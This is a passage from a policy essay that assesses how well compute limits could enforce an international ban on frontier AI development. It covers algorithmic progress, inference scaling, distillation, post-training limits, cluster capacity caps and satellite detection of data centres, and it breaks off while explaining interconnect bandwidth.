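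Over a long ban, any schedule for lowering the limit would eventually make it too low to enforce. Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they say could take decades. If g is only 3, ten years of progress would lower a limit of 10^24 operations to 1.7 × 10^19, which one H100 at full speed can do in less than five hours. Barnett concludes that if progress continues unchecked, controlling compute will eventually become infeasible, for example once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model. If g were 1.3, ten years would lower the limit only about 14-fold. A long ban therefore has to slow the growth of E itself.

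### A list of permitted methods

One approach is to allow large runs only if they use methods on an approved list. If the list didn't change, E would stay roughly constant, and a limit on raw operations would again work as a limit on effective compute.

Under the approval procedure in MIRI's draft, the authorities could use such a list to refuse any run above 10^22 operations that uses unfamiliar methods. This would support MIRI's gamble on the upper limit, which assumes methods from before the treaty. It would not affect smaller runs, because nobody checks their methods.

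The list would have to cover data as well as algorithms. If Epoch AI is right that much recent progress comes from better data, a developer could use only approved algorithms and still train a far more capable model. The authorities would have to approve datasets, the models that generate synthetic data, and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Approving each new dataset would be slow, while approving general categories would allow most of the improvements the list was meant to stop.

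Old methods can also improve through better settings. Researchers long considered one simple training procedure much worse than its successor for transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small difference once the settings were right. A list that names procedures but allows any settings therefore still lets E grow somewhat. Restricting the settings too would prevent this, but it would make ordinary work much harder because the best settings vary with model size.

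Inspectors must also verify that a run uses the methods its developer declared. That requires the sampled re-runs and access to secret code discussed earlier, which are much harder to arrange than a count of chip-hours. The list is therefore better suited to approving runs than to triggering enforcement. If a developer departs from the list without permission, a monitor may learn of the violation only from an audit or an informant.

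### Restricting the research

The remaining option is to stop people from finding better methods. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. They intend the prohibition to be narrow, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. Barnett thinks some restrictions of this kind would probably be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months.

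A research ban is by far the most intrusive of the three substitutes, because it restricts what people may investigate and publish, while a compute limit applies only to expensive machines. A narrow ban may also miss a dangerous discovery, because a method for training a medical model more efficiently might work just as well for a general one.

A cap on compute should already slow some research into better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review and small experiments by a University of Chicago team. The team found that the largest past advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and that they took a lot of compute to develop and test. If future breakthroughs are similar, a laboratory restricted to 10^24 operations would have trouble finding methods that help only in larger runs, and it would gain nothing from them while it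 stayed below the limit.

It is unclear how much protection this gives. A run of 10^24 operations is almost a hundred times the size at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated their 3,360-fold gain, so the cap would allow many large experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that researchers might learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones, or make progress without experiments at all. Developing better data might not take much compute either. With the cap, less would depend on a research ban, but the ban would still be necessary.

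Enforcement would depend on knowing who the important researchers are and what they work on. Barnett suggests tracking and regularly interviewing them, and sees an advantage in how few people can meaningfully advance the frontier. If several of them joined a secret government programme, others might notice their absence. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments might also keep inspectors out of classified laboratories that were doing no forbidden work, and rivals would then have no way to confirm that the laboratories were complying.

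These checks don't produce a number that could trigger enforcement. An interview may reveal that someone is working on a forbidden method, but a person has to judge how serious the violation is. The prohibition protects the compute limit by keeping g low, and the count of raw operations is still the number a monitor can act on.

That protection also depends on people doing the research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could automate the work. Inspectors would then have to find out what existing models were doing, and a limit on new training runs does not provide that information.

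## What escapes a limit on training compute?

A limit on training runs restricts the making of new models. The most important sources of capability it can miss are extra computation when a model is used, further training of existing models, training on a stronger model's outputs, and AI agents that do AI research. Rule-writers could catch some of these by counting more operations, but others involve no training, so a monitor would have to measure something else.

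### More computation per answer

A model often does better on a problem if its user lets it reason for longer or try several times. Its parameters stay the same, so this adds nothing to its training compute.

Repeated attempts show how large the effect can be. If a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in 50 attempts is 92 per cent, by the formula given earlier for random audits. But somebody has to recognise the correct answer, which is easy when the answer is a computer program that must pass a test and hard when it is a research plan. More attempts also don't help with a problem the model can never solve.

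Researchers express the benefit as an exchange rate between training and inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) reviewed several techniques in *Trading off compute in training and inference* and found that, as a rule of thumb, each can cut training compute about tenfold if inference compute rises somewhat more than tenfold. Where a program can easily check answers and failures do little harm, a user can usefully increase inference compute up to a million times. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* simplifies the rule to a tenfold saving for a tenfold increase. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar rate, at which ten times more inference compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute.

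MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares the rule with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70 per cent, a model trained with 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens of inference, and one trained with 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although MIRI gives the figure as 1.4. The difference in inference operations is probably smaller, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses fewer operations per token. If developers had split the extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, the smaller model would have about a third of the parameters and need only 4.5 times as many operations.

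On questions like these, a model trained at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations can therefore match one trained with ten times as much compute. The extra computation needed is trivial. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, 1.6 million tokens take about 1.2 × 10^17 operations, which one H100 at full speed can perform in two minutes.

Increasing inference compute may even improve performance more than increasing training compute by the same factor. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two using OpenAI's charts of its o1 model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. He found that a hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns against drawing strong conclusions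 from this, because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis.

Developers can also plan for heavy inference from the start. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) looks for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between training a model and making repeated attempts with it. The best choice was consistently a small model trained on far more data than would make sense if only training compute counted, because a small model uses little compute per attempt. A ban therefore cannot rely on capable models being large and hard to run.

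Extra inference can make up for less training compute, often over a range of a few orders of magnitude, but beyond that it helps less and less, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reports that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of inference can overcome, so a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. Getting past a plateau takes substantial research, which a research ban could slow. It is unclear whether MIRI's draft bans this research. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes any that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, but its general prohibition on research towards superintelligence might still cover them. Scher and colleagues warn that a major innovation in the use of inference could threaten the agreement with little notice.

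*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that rule-writers disagree about whether to add inference to the training total. The main difficulty is that a model's total inference depends on its popularity. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a widely used model's inference can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A harmless chatbot would exceed the limit after enough conversations, while a dangerous model that a few people used for one purpose might stay below it. A separate limit for each task would track danger more closely, but someone would have to decide where one task ends and the next begins.

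A safety margin is more practical. If inference is worth about a factor of ten in training, negotiators can set the training limit ten times lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists proposed limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, so a tenfold correction is small compared with the disagreement about where to put the limit. The margin would be too small if somebody found a way past the plateaus.

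### Further training of existing models

MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training deals with models that already exist when a treaty begins. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations existed in mid-2025. Anyone can download the parameters of many of these models, so a treaty could not prevent people from using them. It could still prevent large changes to them, because such changes take a lot of computation.

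A fixed limit on operations is stricter for larger models, which is useful because larger models tend to be more capable. In reinforcement learning, producing a token and then training on it takes about eight operations per active parameter. At that rate, 10^23 operations are enough for about 340 billion tokens with a model that has 37 billion active parameters, but only 34 billion tokens with a model ten times that size.

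Some developers had exceeded this limit before MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had taken 3.3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. Scher and colleagues put R1's total at about 4 × 10^24, which leaves roughly 7 × 10^23 for post-training. Because the total is rounded, the post-training figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24, but even the lowest value is twice the limit.

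Leading companies seldom publish the size of their post-training runs, so figures for the newest models are guesswork. If post-training still used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, as it once did, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would have received another 5 × 10^24 in post-training, fifty times MIRI's limit. The share has since grown, so the largest post-training runs are probably bigger than that.

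These runs are training, so a good definition of training compute is enough to bring them under the rule. The definition has to include rollouts and add up successive runs on the same model, and MIRI's draft does not explicitly do either.

A limit on post-training is harder to enforce than one on pre-training, because the cap on unmonitored clusters gives much weaker protection. MIRI's draft would leave 16 H100s unmonitored. At 50 per cent utilisation, they would take two years to reach the pre-training limit of 10^24 operations, but only 73 days to reach the post-training limit of 10^23. Reinforcement learning usually runs less efficiently, but even at 10 per cent utilisation, reaching the post-training limit would take a year, half the time needed for pre-training.

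Some harmful changes to a model need very little computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning disabled models' safety training. No workable compute limit would catch such a small run. But removing safeguards mostly gives access to abilities the model already has, so this gap matters less for preventing a superintelligence than for preventing misuse.

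### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, and its own operation count leaves out the larger model's training. Suppose a model like DeepSeek-V3 writes a trillion tokens of text and a developer trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on them. The total depends on what the rule includes:

| Operations included | Total |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 4.8 × 10^22 |
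| Training the small model and writing the text | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Training both models and writing the text | 3.4 × 10^24 |

The run exceeds MIRI's limit of 10^24 for a new model only if the rule includes the large model's training. If the small model had existed before the treaty, the run would count as post-training, and including the operations used to write the text would be enough to put it over the limit of 10^23.

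Counting the large model's training compute toward the distilled model's total would close the gap in principle, but it would forbid far more than a ban needs to. Even a weak model would take on the full total if it had learned from a large model's outputs. So much text on the web now comes from large models that few new language models would avoid this. A monitor would also have to trace where the training data came from. Ansari found in an earlier study that reported compute lacks independent checks, and this problem extends to distillation.

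Controlling how training data is generated would work better than counting the large model's operations. The list of approved techniques in MIRI's draft would govern data generation, among other methods. Developers would also have to give inspectors access to all their code and training data before any run above 10^22 operations. The inspectors could then refuse a run that relied on a powerful model's outputs, but nobody would check the data for smaller runs.

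A model that only imitates another normally cannot surpass it, so distillation mainly spreads existing abilities. It can also improve on them when the larger model uses extra inference to produce better outputs than usual. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls this "inference-during-training". A developer uses a lot of inference compute to complete a task well, then trains a model on the results. The trained model may do in one attempt what previously took many, and the developer can use it to produce the next set of training data.

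A developer could use unrestricted inference to produce training data, then make a more capable model with a fairly small training run. The operation count would reveal this if it included the operations that produced the data, as the European Commission's rule does for non-public data. A treaty should explicitly adopt the same rule, because the training run alone may account for only a small part of the total computation.

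### Existing models as researchers

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a long task. Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* that much of an agent's ability can come from this software, or "scaffolding". A developer can therefore make an existing model more useful without training it further.

Agents that do AI research pose the most serious problem for a ban. If they discovered more efficient algorithms, training a dangerous model would take less compute. Barnett warns that such agents could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Companies also have a strong incentive to build them, because their danger is less obvious than that of a model that can cause harm directly.

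Even a small cluster can run many agents. Suppose 16 H100s run a model with 37 billion active parameters at 10 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. They would produce about 21,000 tokens a second, enough for more than 400 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, agentic inference capacity also grew faster than compute capacity, increasing 4.6-fold in a year compared with 2.6-fold.

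Four hundred copies may accomplish less than four hundred researchers. The model might be too weak for original work, and AI research also needs experiments, which would compete with the agents for the same 16 chips. But nobody knows how many capable agents a breakthrough would take.

No definition of training can cover this work, because the agents change no parameters until somebody uses their discoveries. A monitor would have to check what the chips are running. Barnett suggests either detecting forbidden work, such as AI research or the development of biological weapons, or verifying that chips run only approved models. Verifying models would be easier to automate, since comparing a model with a list takes less judgement than telling AI research from ordinary programming. Either approach would have to cover small clusters too, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

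### Can a ban leave inference alone?

MIRI proposes imposing the ban before any catastrophically dangerous model exists. People could continue to run existing models because, in Barnett's view, these are not catastrophically dangerous. This would preserve most of AI's current benefits and make the ban more politically acceptable. Scher and colleagues agree that once a dangerous model existed, governments would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures.

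The argument works if existing models are safe to leave alone, which is a demanding condition. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to build a model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. An existing model must therefore remain safe even with much more inference, better scaffolding and up to 10^23 operations of further training. Testers cannot try the scaffolding that people will invent during a ban that lasts decades.

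The condition also becomes harder to meet the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that developments such as inference scaling could change this. The ban would also leave in use any stronger models that companies release in the meantime.

Dangerous amounts of inference may require large clusters. Barnett notes that such inference might then be feasible only at sites that inspectors already monitor. GovAI gives a reason to expect the first human-level systems to need large clusters. If their performance depends on inference, the best system could use many orders of magnitude more compute than weaker ones, so its owner could run fewer copies at once.

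But Barnett himself estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. The two claims are compatible because they concern different uses. A single copy needs only enough chips to hold the model and produce answers at a useful speed, while thousands of copies, or very long searches for an answer, need a large cluster. Monitoring large clusters therefore helps when the danger comes from running a model at large scale, but not when one copy's advice is enough to cause harm, for example by guiding a novice through making a weapon.

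The protection may also be temporary. Ansari says in *Beyond Training* that the cost of reaching a given capability is falling even faster for inference than for training. A system that needs a conspicuous data centre when it first appears could later run on a cluster too small for anyone to notice.

### Rules for inference

Existing compute thresholds barely address what a limit on training compute misses. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) examined the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's emerging, non-statutory code. All three tie their thresholds to training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference with a finished model.

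Ansari illustrates the gap with a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses much more inference. These figures do not come from an experiment, and Villalobos and Atkinson expect a single technique to give a tenfold saving, not a hundredfold one.

The study keeps training thresholds as a first filter and assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict what happens afterwards. Fifteen of them use technology that commercial providers already use for tasks such as counting each customer's tokens, checking customers' identities, limiting request rates and suspending accounts. The study does not propose a numerical threshold for inference.

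A provider could estimate a customer's computation from token counts, at two operations per active parameter for each token, and alert the authorities when the monthly total passed a set amount. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a related scheme in which chips report their computation to an international agency, and anyone who trains or runs AI above a threshold has to meet agreed standards. A company with many ordinary customers could exceed such a threshold as easily as a secret research project, so exceeding it could justify questions but little more. A monitor would learn much more from the queries themselves, but Ansari considers reading them legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting.

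Most of the 20 mechanisms also depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, but an international ban has to work against a state running models on its own hardware. Ansari rated 17 of the mechanisms inadequate against such a state and none fully adequate. The three with partial value were hardware-based proof of what software is running, cryptographic signatures on agents' tool use, and limits on request rates. These ratings are one person's judgement, and a second rater checked only a sample of the separate ratings for technical readiness. The general finding is still convincing, because a state that owns its chips has no outside provider to count its tokens or close its account.

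Ansari argues that controls on training and inference can substitute for each other only while developers cannot easily swap one kind of compute for the other. Once they can, a rule on training shifts activity to inference, and a rule on inference shifts it to fine-tuning. Hardware-based controls then matter more, because the same chips do both training and inference. For example, a cap on a cluster's capacity limits both how quickly its owner can train a model and how many copies they can run.

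## Does the size of a cluster make a better line?

A capacity trigger applies to a cluster's top speed, whatever work the cluster is doing, so a monitor can act before training starts. An inspector can calculate that speed from the number and type of chips alone, without seeing the operator's secret code or data.

Proposals differ on what happens when a cluster crosses the line. MIRI's draft treaty allows large clusters only in declared facilities that inspectors can enter and monitor, so keeping one anywhere else is a violation. Two other proposals add a higher cap that no cluster may exceed, even with inspectors present.

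### The proposed caps

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for computing capacity as well as one for training runs. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the order required reporting for any single data centre with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second and connections of 100 gigabits per second. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same two figures but did not require the machines to be in one data centre.

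MIRI's cap on unmonitored clusters is 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. The figure in the US order is about 6,300 times higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, three of which set capacity caps: MIRI's draft, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI.

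| Rule | Cap, operations per second | Size in H100s, at 16 bits | What crossing it means | Time for a cluster at the cap to reach the rule's upper threshold for a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order (revoked) | 10^20 | 101,000 | Report to the government | 12 days, to 10^26 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 | 101,000 | Prohibited | 116 days, to 10^27 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 | 1,010 | Licence required | 32 years, to 10^27 |
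| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 | 10,100 | Prohibited | 3.2 years, to 10^27 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 | 101 | Licence required | 317 years, to 10^27 |
| MIRI draft | 1.58 × 10^16 | 16 | Declared site and monitoring required | 2 years, to 10^24 |

The times are calculated for chips running at full 16-bit speed. With 8-bit numbers an H100 is twice as fast, so about 50,000 of them reach 10^20 operations per second. A cap in plain operations per second therefore has to specify the number format. MIRI avoids most of this problem by also stating its cap as a Total Processing Performance of 253,440, a measure that gives nearly the same result in either format.

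Of the three proposals, MIRI's sets by far the lowest cap on clusters that can run without a license or monitoring, yet a cluster at that cap would take the least time to complete a prohibited run. This is because the other two proposals prohibit only runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The proposals differ mainly over how much computation is dangerous. If 10^24 operations were enough to train a dangerous model, a cluster at the licensing cap in *Keep the Future Human* could train one in 12 days.

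The upper caps in the other two proposals would slow a government that expelled its inspectors. A cluster at the upper cap in *A Narrow Path* would still need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations. MIRI's draft sets no upper cap on declared clusters, so one with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 in less than three hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state might break out of the treaty too quickly for others to stop it. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen a breakout to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing models, and they rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty.

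### How a cap on speed limits a run

A capacity cap limits the size of a training run by making a large run slow. MIRI's times for 16 H100s, 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, assume 8-bit numbers and half the peak rate:

> 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

With 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the cluster would take 15 days and four years. A cautious rule-writer might instead assume 8-bit numbers and full utilisation, which would reduce the times to less than four days and one year.

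A negotiator can also start from a limit on training runs and work out the cap:

> largest unmonitored cluster = limit on a run ÷ (speed each chip achieves × shortest acceptable time)

Sixteen chips, each performing 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. The choice of two years is a judgement. MIRI wants the treaty to last for decades if necessary, so a patient group could finish a prohibited run early in the treaty's life. The group would have to keep about $500,000 worth of chips running and prevent anyone from talking about it. Scher and colleagues call this "somewhat impractical", but they accept that a group could easily reach 10^22 operations on undeclared chips.

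The cap is also only as good as the limit on runs behind it. Someone who considers new models safe up to 5 × 10^26 operations, the estimated size of the largest runs in 2025, could allow unmonitored clusters of 8,000 H100s and keep the same two-year delay. Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If 10^24 is the dangerous level today, three of the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier give these results after two years:

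| Improvement per year | Dangerous level after two years | Time needed on 16 H100s | Largest cluster that would still need two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 H100s |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days | Less than half an H100 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^20 | 5 hours | Less than a hundredth of an H100 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the cap would have to fall below two H100s within two years. Scher and colleagues suggest their cap might need to be lower, perhaps eight H100-equivalents, but halving it would offset less than eight months of threefold annual progress. Under their draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This procedure is fast enough to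 respond to a sudden discovery, but inspectors would still have to find ever smaller clusters.

### What outsiders can see

How hard a cluster is to find depends mostly on its size. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what each size of facility looks like from outside. The times again assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | MIRI's judgement | Time to 10^24 operations |
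|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Probably possible to locate | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Quite difficult below this size | 117 days |

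Cooling equipment is the most useful clue because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs as much cooling as a much larger building. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building is unusual. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks ordinary, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

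Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of 10 MW largely on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every facility above 10 MW and missed every one below, but there were only four below, the largest at 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single public analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities.

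Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres provides a larger test. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers follow up news reports, announcements and permits, then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate a site's power from the type, number and size of its cooling units, then use that power to estimate the number of chips. At one building in Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure given in a permit.

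About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger mistakes happen when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Estimating the number of chips from the power adds more error, because researchers often have to infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases.

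These methods are accurate enough for a cap of around 10^20 operations per second. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has the capacity of 199,000 H100s. Measured in 16-bit operations, that is nearly twice the upper cap in *Keep the Future Human*, so the site would exceed the cap even if the estimate were 1.4 times too high. No comparable method works for a cap of 16 chips.

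Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten used an earlier figure of 15 per cent. The rest may not be hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and mostly on the United States. But nearly all the sites it has found belong to companies that were not trying to hide them, and it often began with an announcement or a news report, neither of which a state would provide for a secret project.

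One of Epoch AI's examples casts some doubt on MIRI's judgement that clusters of 10,000 chips can probably be found. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI recognised some in Mississippi partly because they looked like an Amazon site it already knew, which would not help with an unfamiliar design. It expects this kind of building to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

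Satellite images are best at showing construction. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, with the companies' announcements. It found discrepancies, which suggests that images are a useful check on what operators declare. The study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and the Federation warns that smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings. It agrees with Heim and Pilz (2024) that images cannot show the chips themselves, but argues that they still support a broad estimate of capacity.

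Thermal images can show whether a site is operating. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an image with a resolution of 3.5 metres, in which heat makes a working site's cooling systems and transformers stand out. That site mines cryptocurrency, so heat alone cannot identify an AI cluster.

Electricity use will become a weaker clue to a cluster's size as chips become more efficient. *Google Omaha* projects that by late 2028 the site will have 4.5 times its present computing capacity but use only 1.7 times as much power. At that ratio, if monitors still could not find sites below 10 MW, they might miss clusters of up to about 23,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as a 10 MW site would hold at Omaha's present ratio.

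### If someone is hiding the cluster

The detection limits above apply to sites that their owners don't try to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a secret state cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) similarly concludes that an underwater cluster of 100,000 is technically feasible only under demanding conditions, and that monitors have a better chance of catching it during construction than afterwards.

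MIRI has become more optimistic about finding medium-sized clusters. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. A year later, Scher and colleagues thought intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips. Both judgements could be right if the size at which clusters become detectable lies between those two, but neither is based on a test against a state trying to hide something.

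Even if the optimistic figure is right and monitors can find every cluster of 10,000 H100s or more from outside, a hidden cluster just under that size could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, 300 times MIRI's limit of 10^24. Outside detection alone therefore cannot enforce that limit. It could help much more with the 10^27 limit in the other two proposals, because the same cluster would need more than three years to reach it.

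Purchase records can narrow the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then have at most about a million chips, but those chips could also fill more than 60,000 clusters of 16. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't tell investigators where they are.

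MIRI's draft relies on owners to declare smaller clusters and on domestic authorities to search for undeclared ones. Each country would give the treaty's technical body a register of its clusters above the cap, with locations, chip types and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. A cluster of 1,000 chips can reach 10^24 operations in 12 days, so 90-day updates alone would be too slow. The draft therefore also requires 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves AI chips, which gives inspectors time to act if the owner obeys.

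Under the draft's staged plan, owners would have to report their clusters at once. The authorities would find those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. (The treaty text allows only 120 days for all of them.) The plan's last three deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of exactly 1,000, 100 or 16 chips needs to reach 10^24 operations. But a cluster of 900 chips needs only 13 days, and the authorities might not find it until day 100. Setting each deadline by the largest cluster not yet found would prevent this, but it would make the search much harder. Several undeclared clusters could also work on one training run, although MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret.

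### Clusters with lawful work to do

Monitors using a capacity trigger may suspect an AI cluster where there is none, or flag a real one that is doing nothing dangerous.

Most of the first kind come from buildings that use similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. Paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and large hospitals can also draw that much power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country. Many data centres don't do AI work either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that non-AI computing used more than 80 per cent of data-centre power, although the share has probably fallen since then.

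An inspection can usually show whether a site contains AI chips, because racks of them are easy to recognise from inside. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure none has been converted into a data centre. Each visit is a small burden compared with a mistaken attack, but some suspected sites would be classified government facilities, whose owners would resist visits whether or not they had AI chips. The earlier MIRI report recommends keeping AI chips out of military sites for this reason.

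The second kind of mistake is more common, because large AI clusters have many legitimate uses and outsiders often don't know who is using them. Epoch AI's entry for Omaha lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. MIRI's definition also covers the supercomputers that universities and governments use for science.

MIRI's cap of 16 H100-equivalents is low enough to cover fairly modest equipment. Three standard servers with eight H100s each exceed it if they are in the same building, and so does a single cabinet of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, which holds 72 processors. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are physically close together, even without a connection between them. Read literally, it would treat two companies in the same office block, each with 12 H100s, as having a single covered cluster. A rule that applied only to chips with a common owner or a network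 connection would avoid this, but it would also give a dishonest owner a reason to split ownership on paper.

Under MIRI's draft, a false trigger would do fairly little harm because the owner of a declared cluster could keep using it for permitted work. A large data centre could stay where it is, under private ownership. Smaller clusters, generally those below 1,000 H100-equivalents, would move to monitored facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Governments could offer compensation or subsidised electricity in return. The move would mainly burden universities and small companies that own a few servers, since they would have to give up physical control of them. If inspectors couldn't verify what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off, even if the work was harmless.

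A capacity reading on its own is therefore weak evidence of a forbidden project, but failure to declare a cluster can be much stronger evidence. A laboratory might overlook a rule about three servers, but it would be unlikely to forget to declare 10,000 chips. An undeclared cluster of that size would justify an immediate inspection and probably an order to shut it down until the inspection was finished. A program can compare a declared cluster with the cap by adding up the figures in the register, but it cannot determine why an owner left a cluster out.

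An absolute cap on declared clusters, as in *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, would have more serious effects on lawful users. Registering a cluster above the cap would not make it legal, even if it only served existing models, though the operator might be able to comply by splitting it into separate clusters. Splitting would do little to hinder serving models, because copies of a model can answer different users without exchanging data. Training and many scientific simulations need large numbers of chips to work together, so the cap would restrict them much more. MIRI's draft lets the technical body make exceptions for work it considers safe, and a treaty with an absolute cap would need something similar for scientific supercomputers.

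Dividing a site reduces the danger only if the clusters are actually separate. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. 100,000 chips in one cluster look the same from above as 100,000 chips in ten clusters, so inspectors would have to examine how the chips are connected.

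## Can connection speed define a cluster?

Whether 10,000 chips form one cluster or ten depends on whether they can work on a single job. Several rules use interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips or machines, as the test. In ordinary training, chips that exchange data slowly spend most of their time waiting, so a slow link used to be good evidence that two groups of chips were working separately. It is weaker evidence now because researchers have published training methods that need far less data exchange.

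### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually train a large model on many groups of chips. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each group holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. At every step, each group calculates an update, a small change to every parameter. Before the next step, the groups average their updates so that all the copies stay the same.

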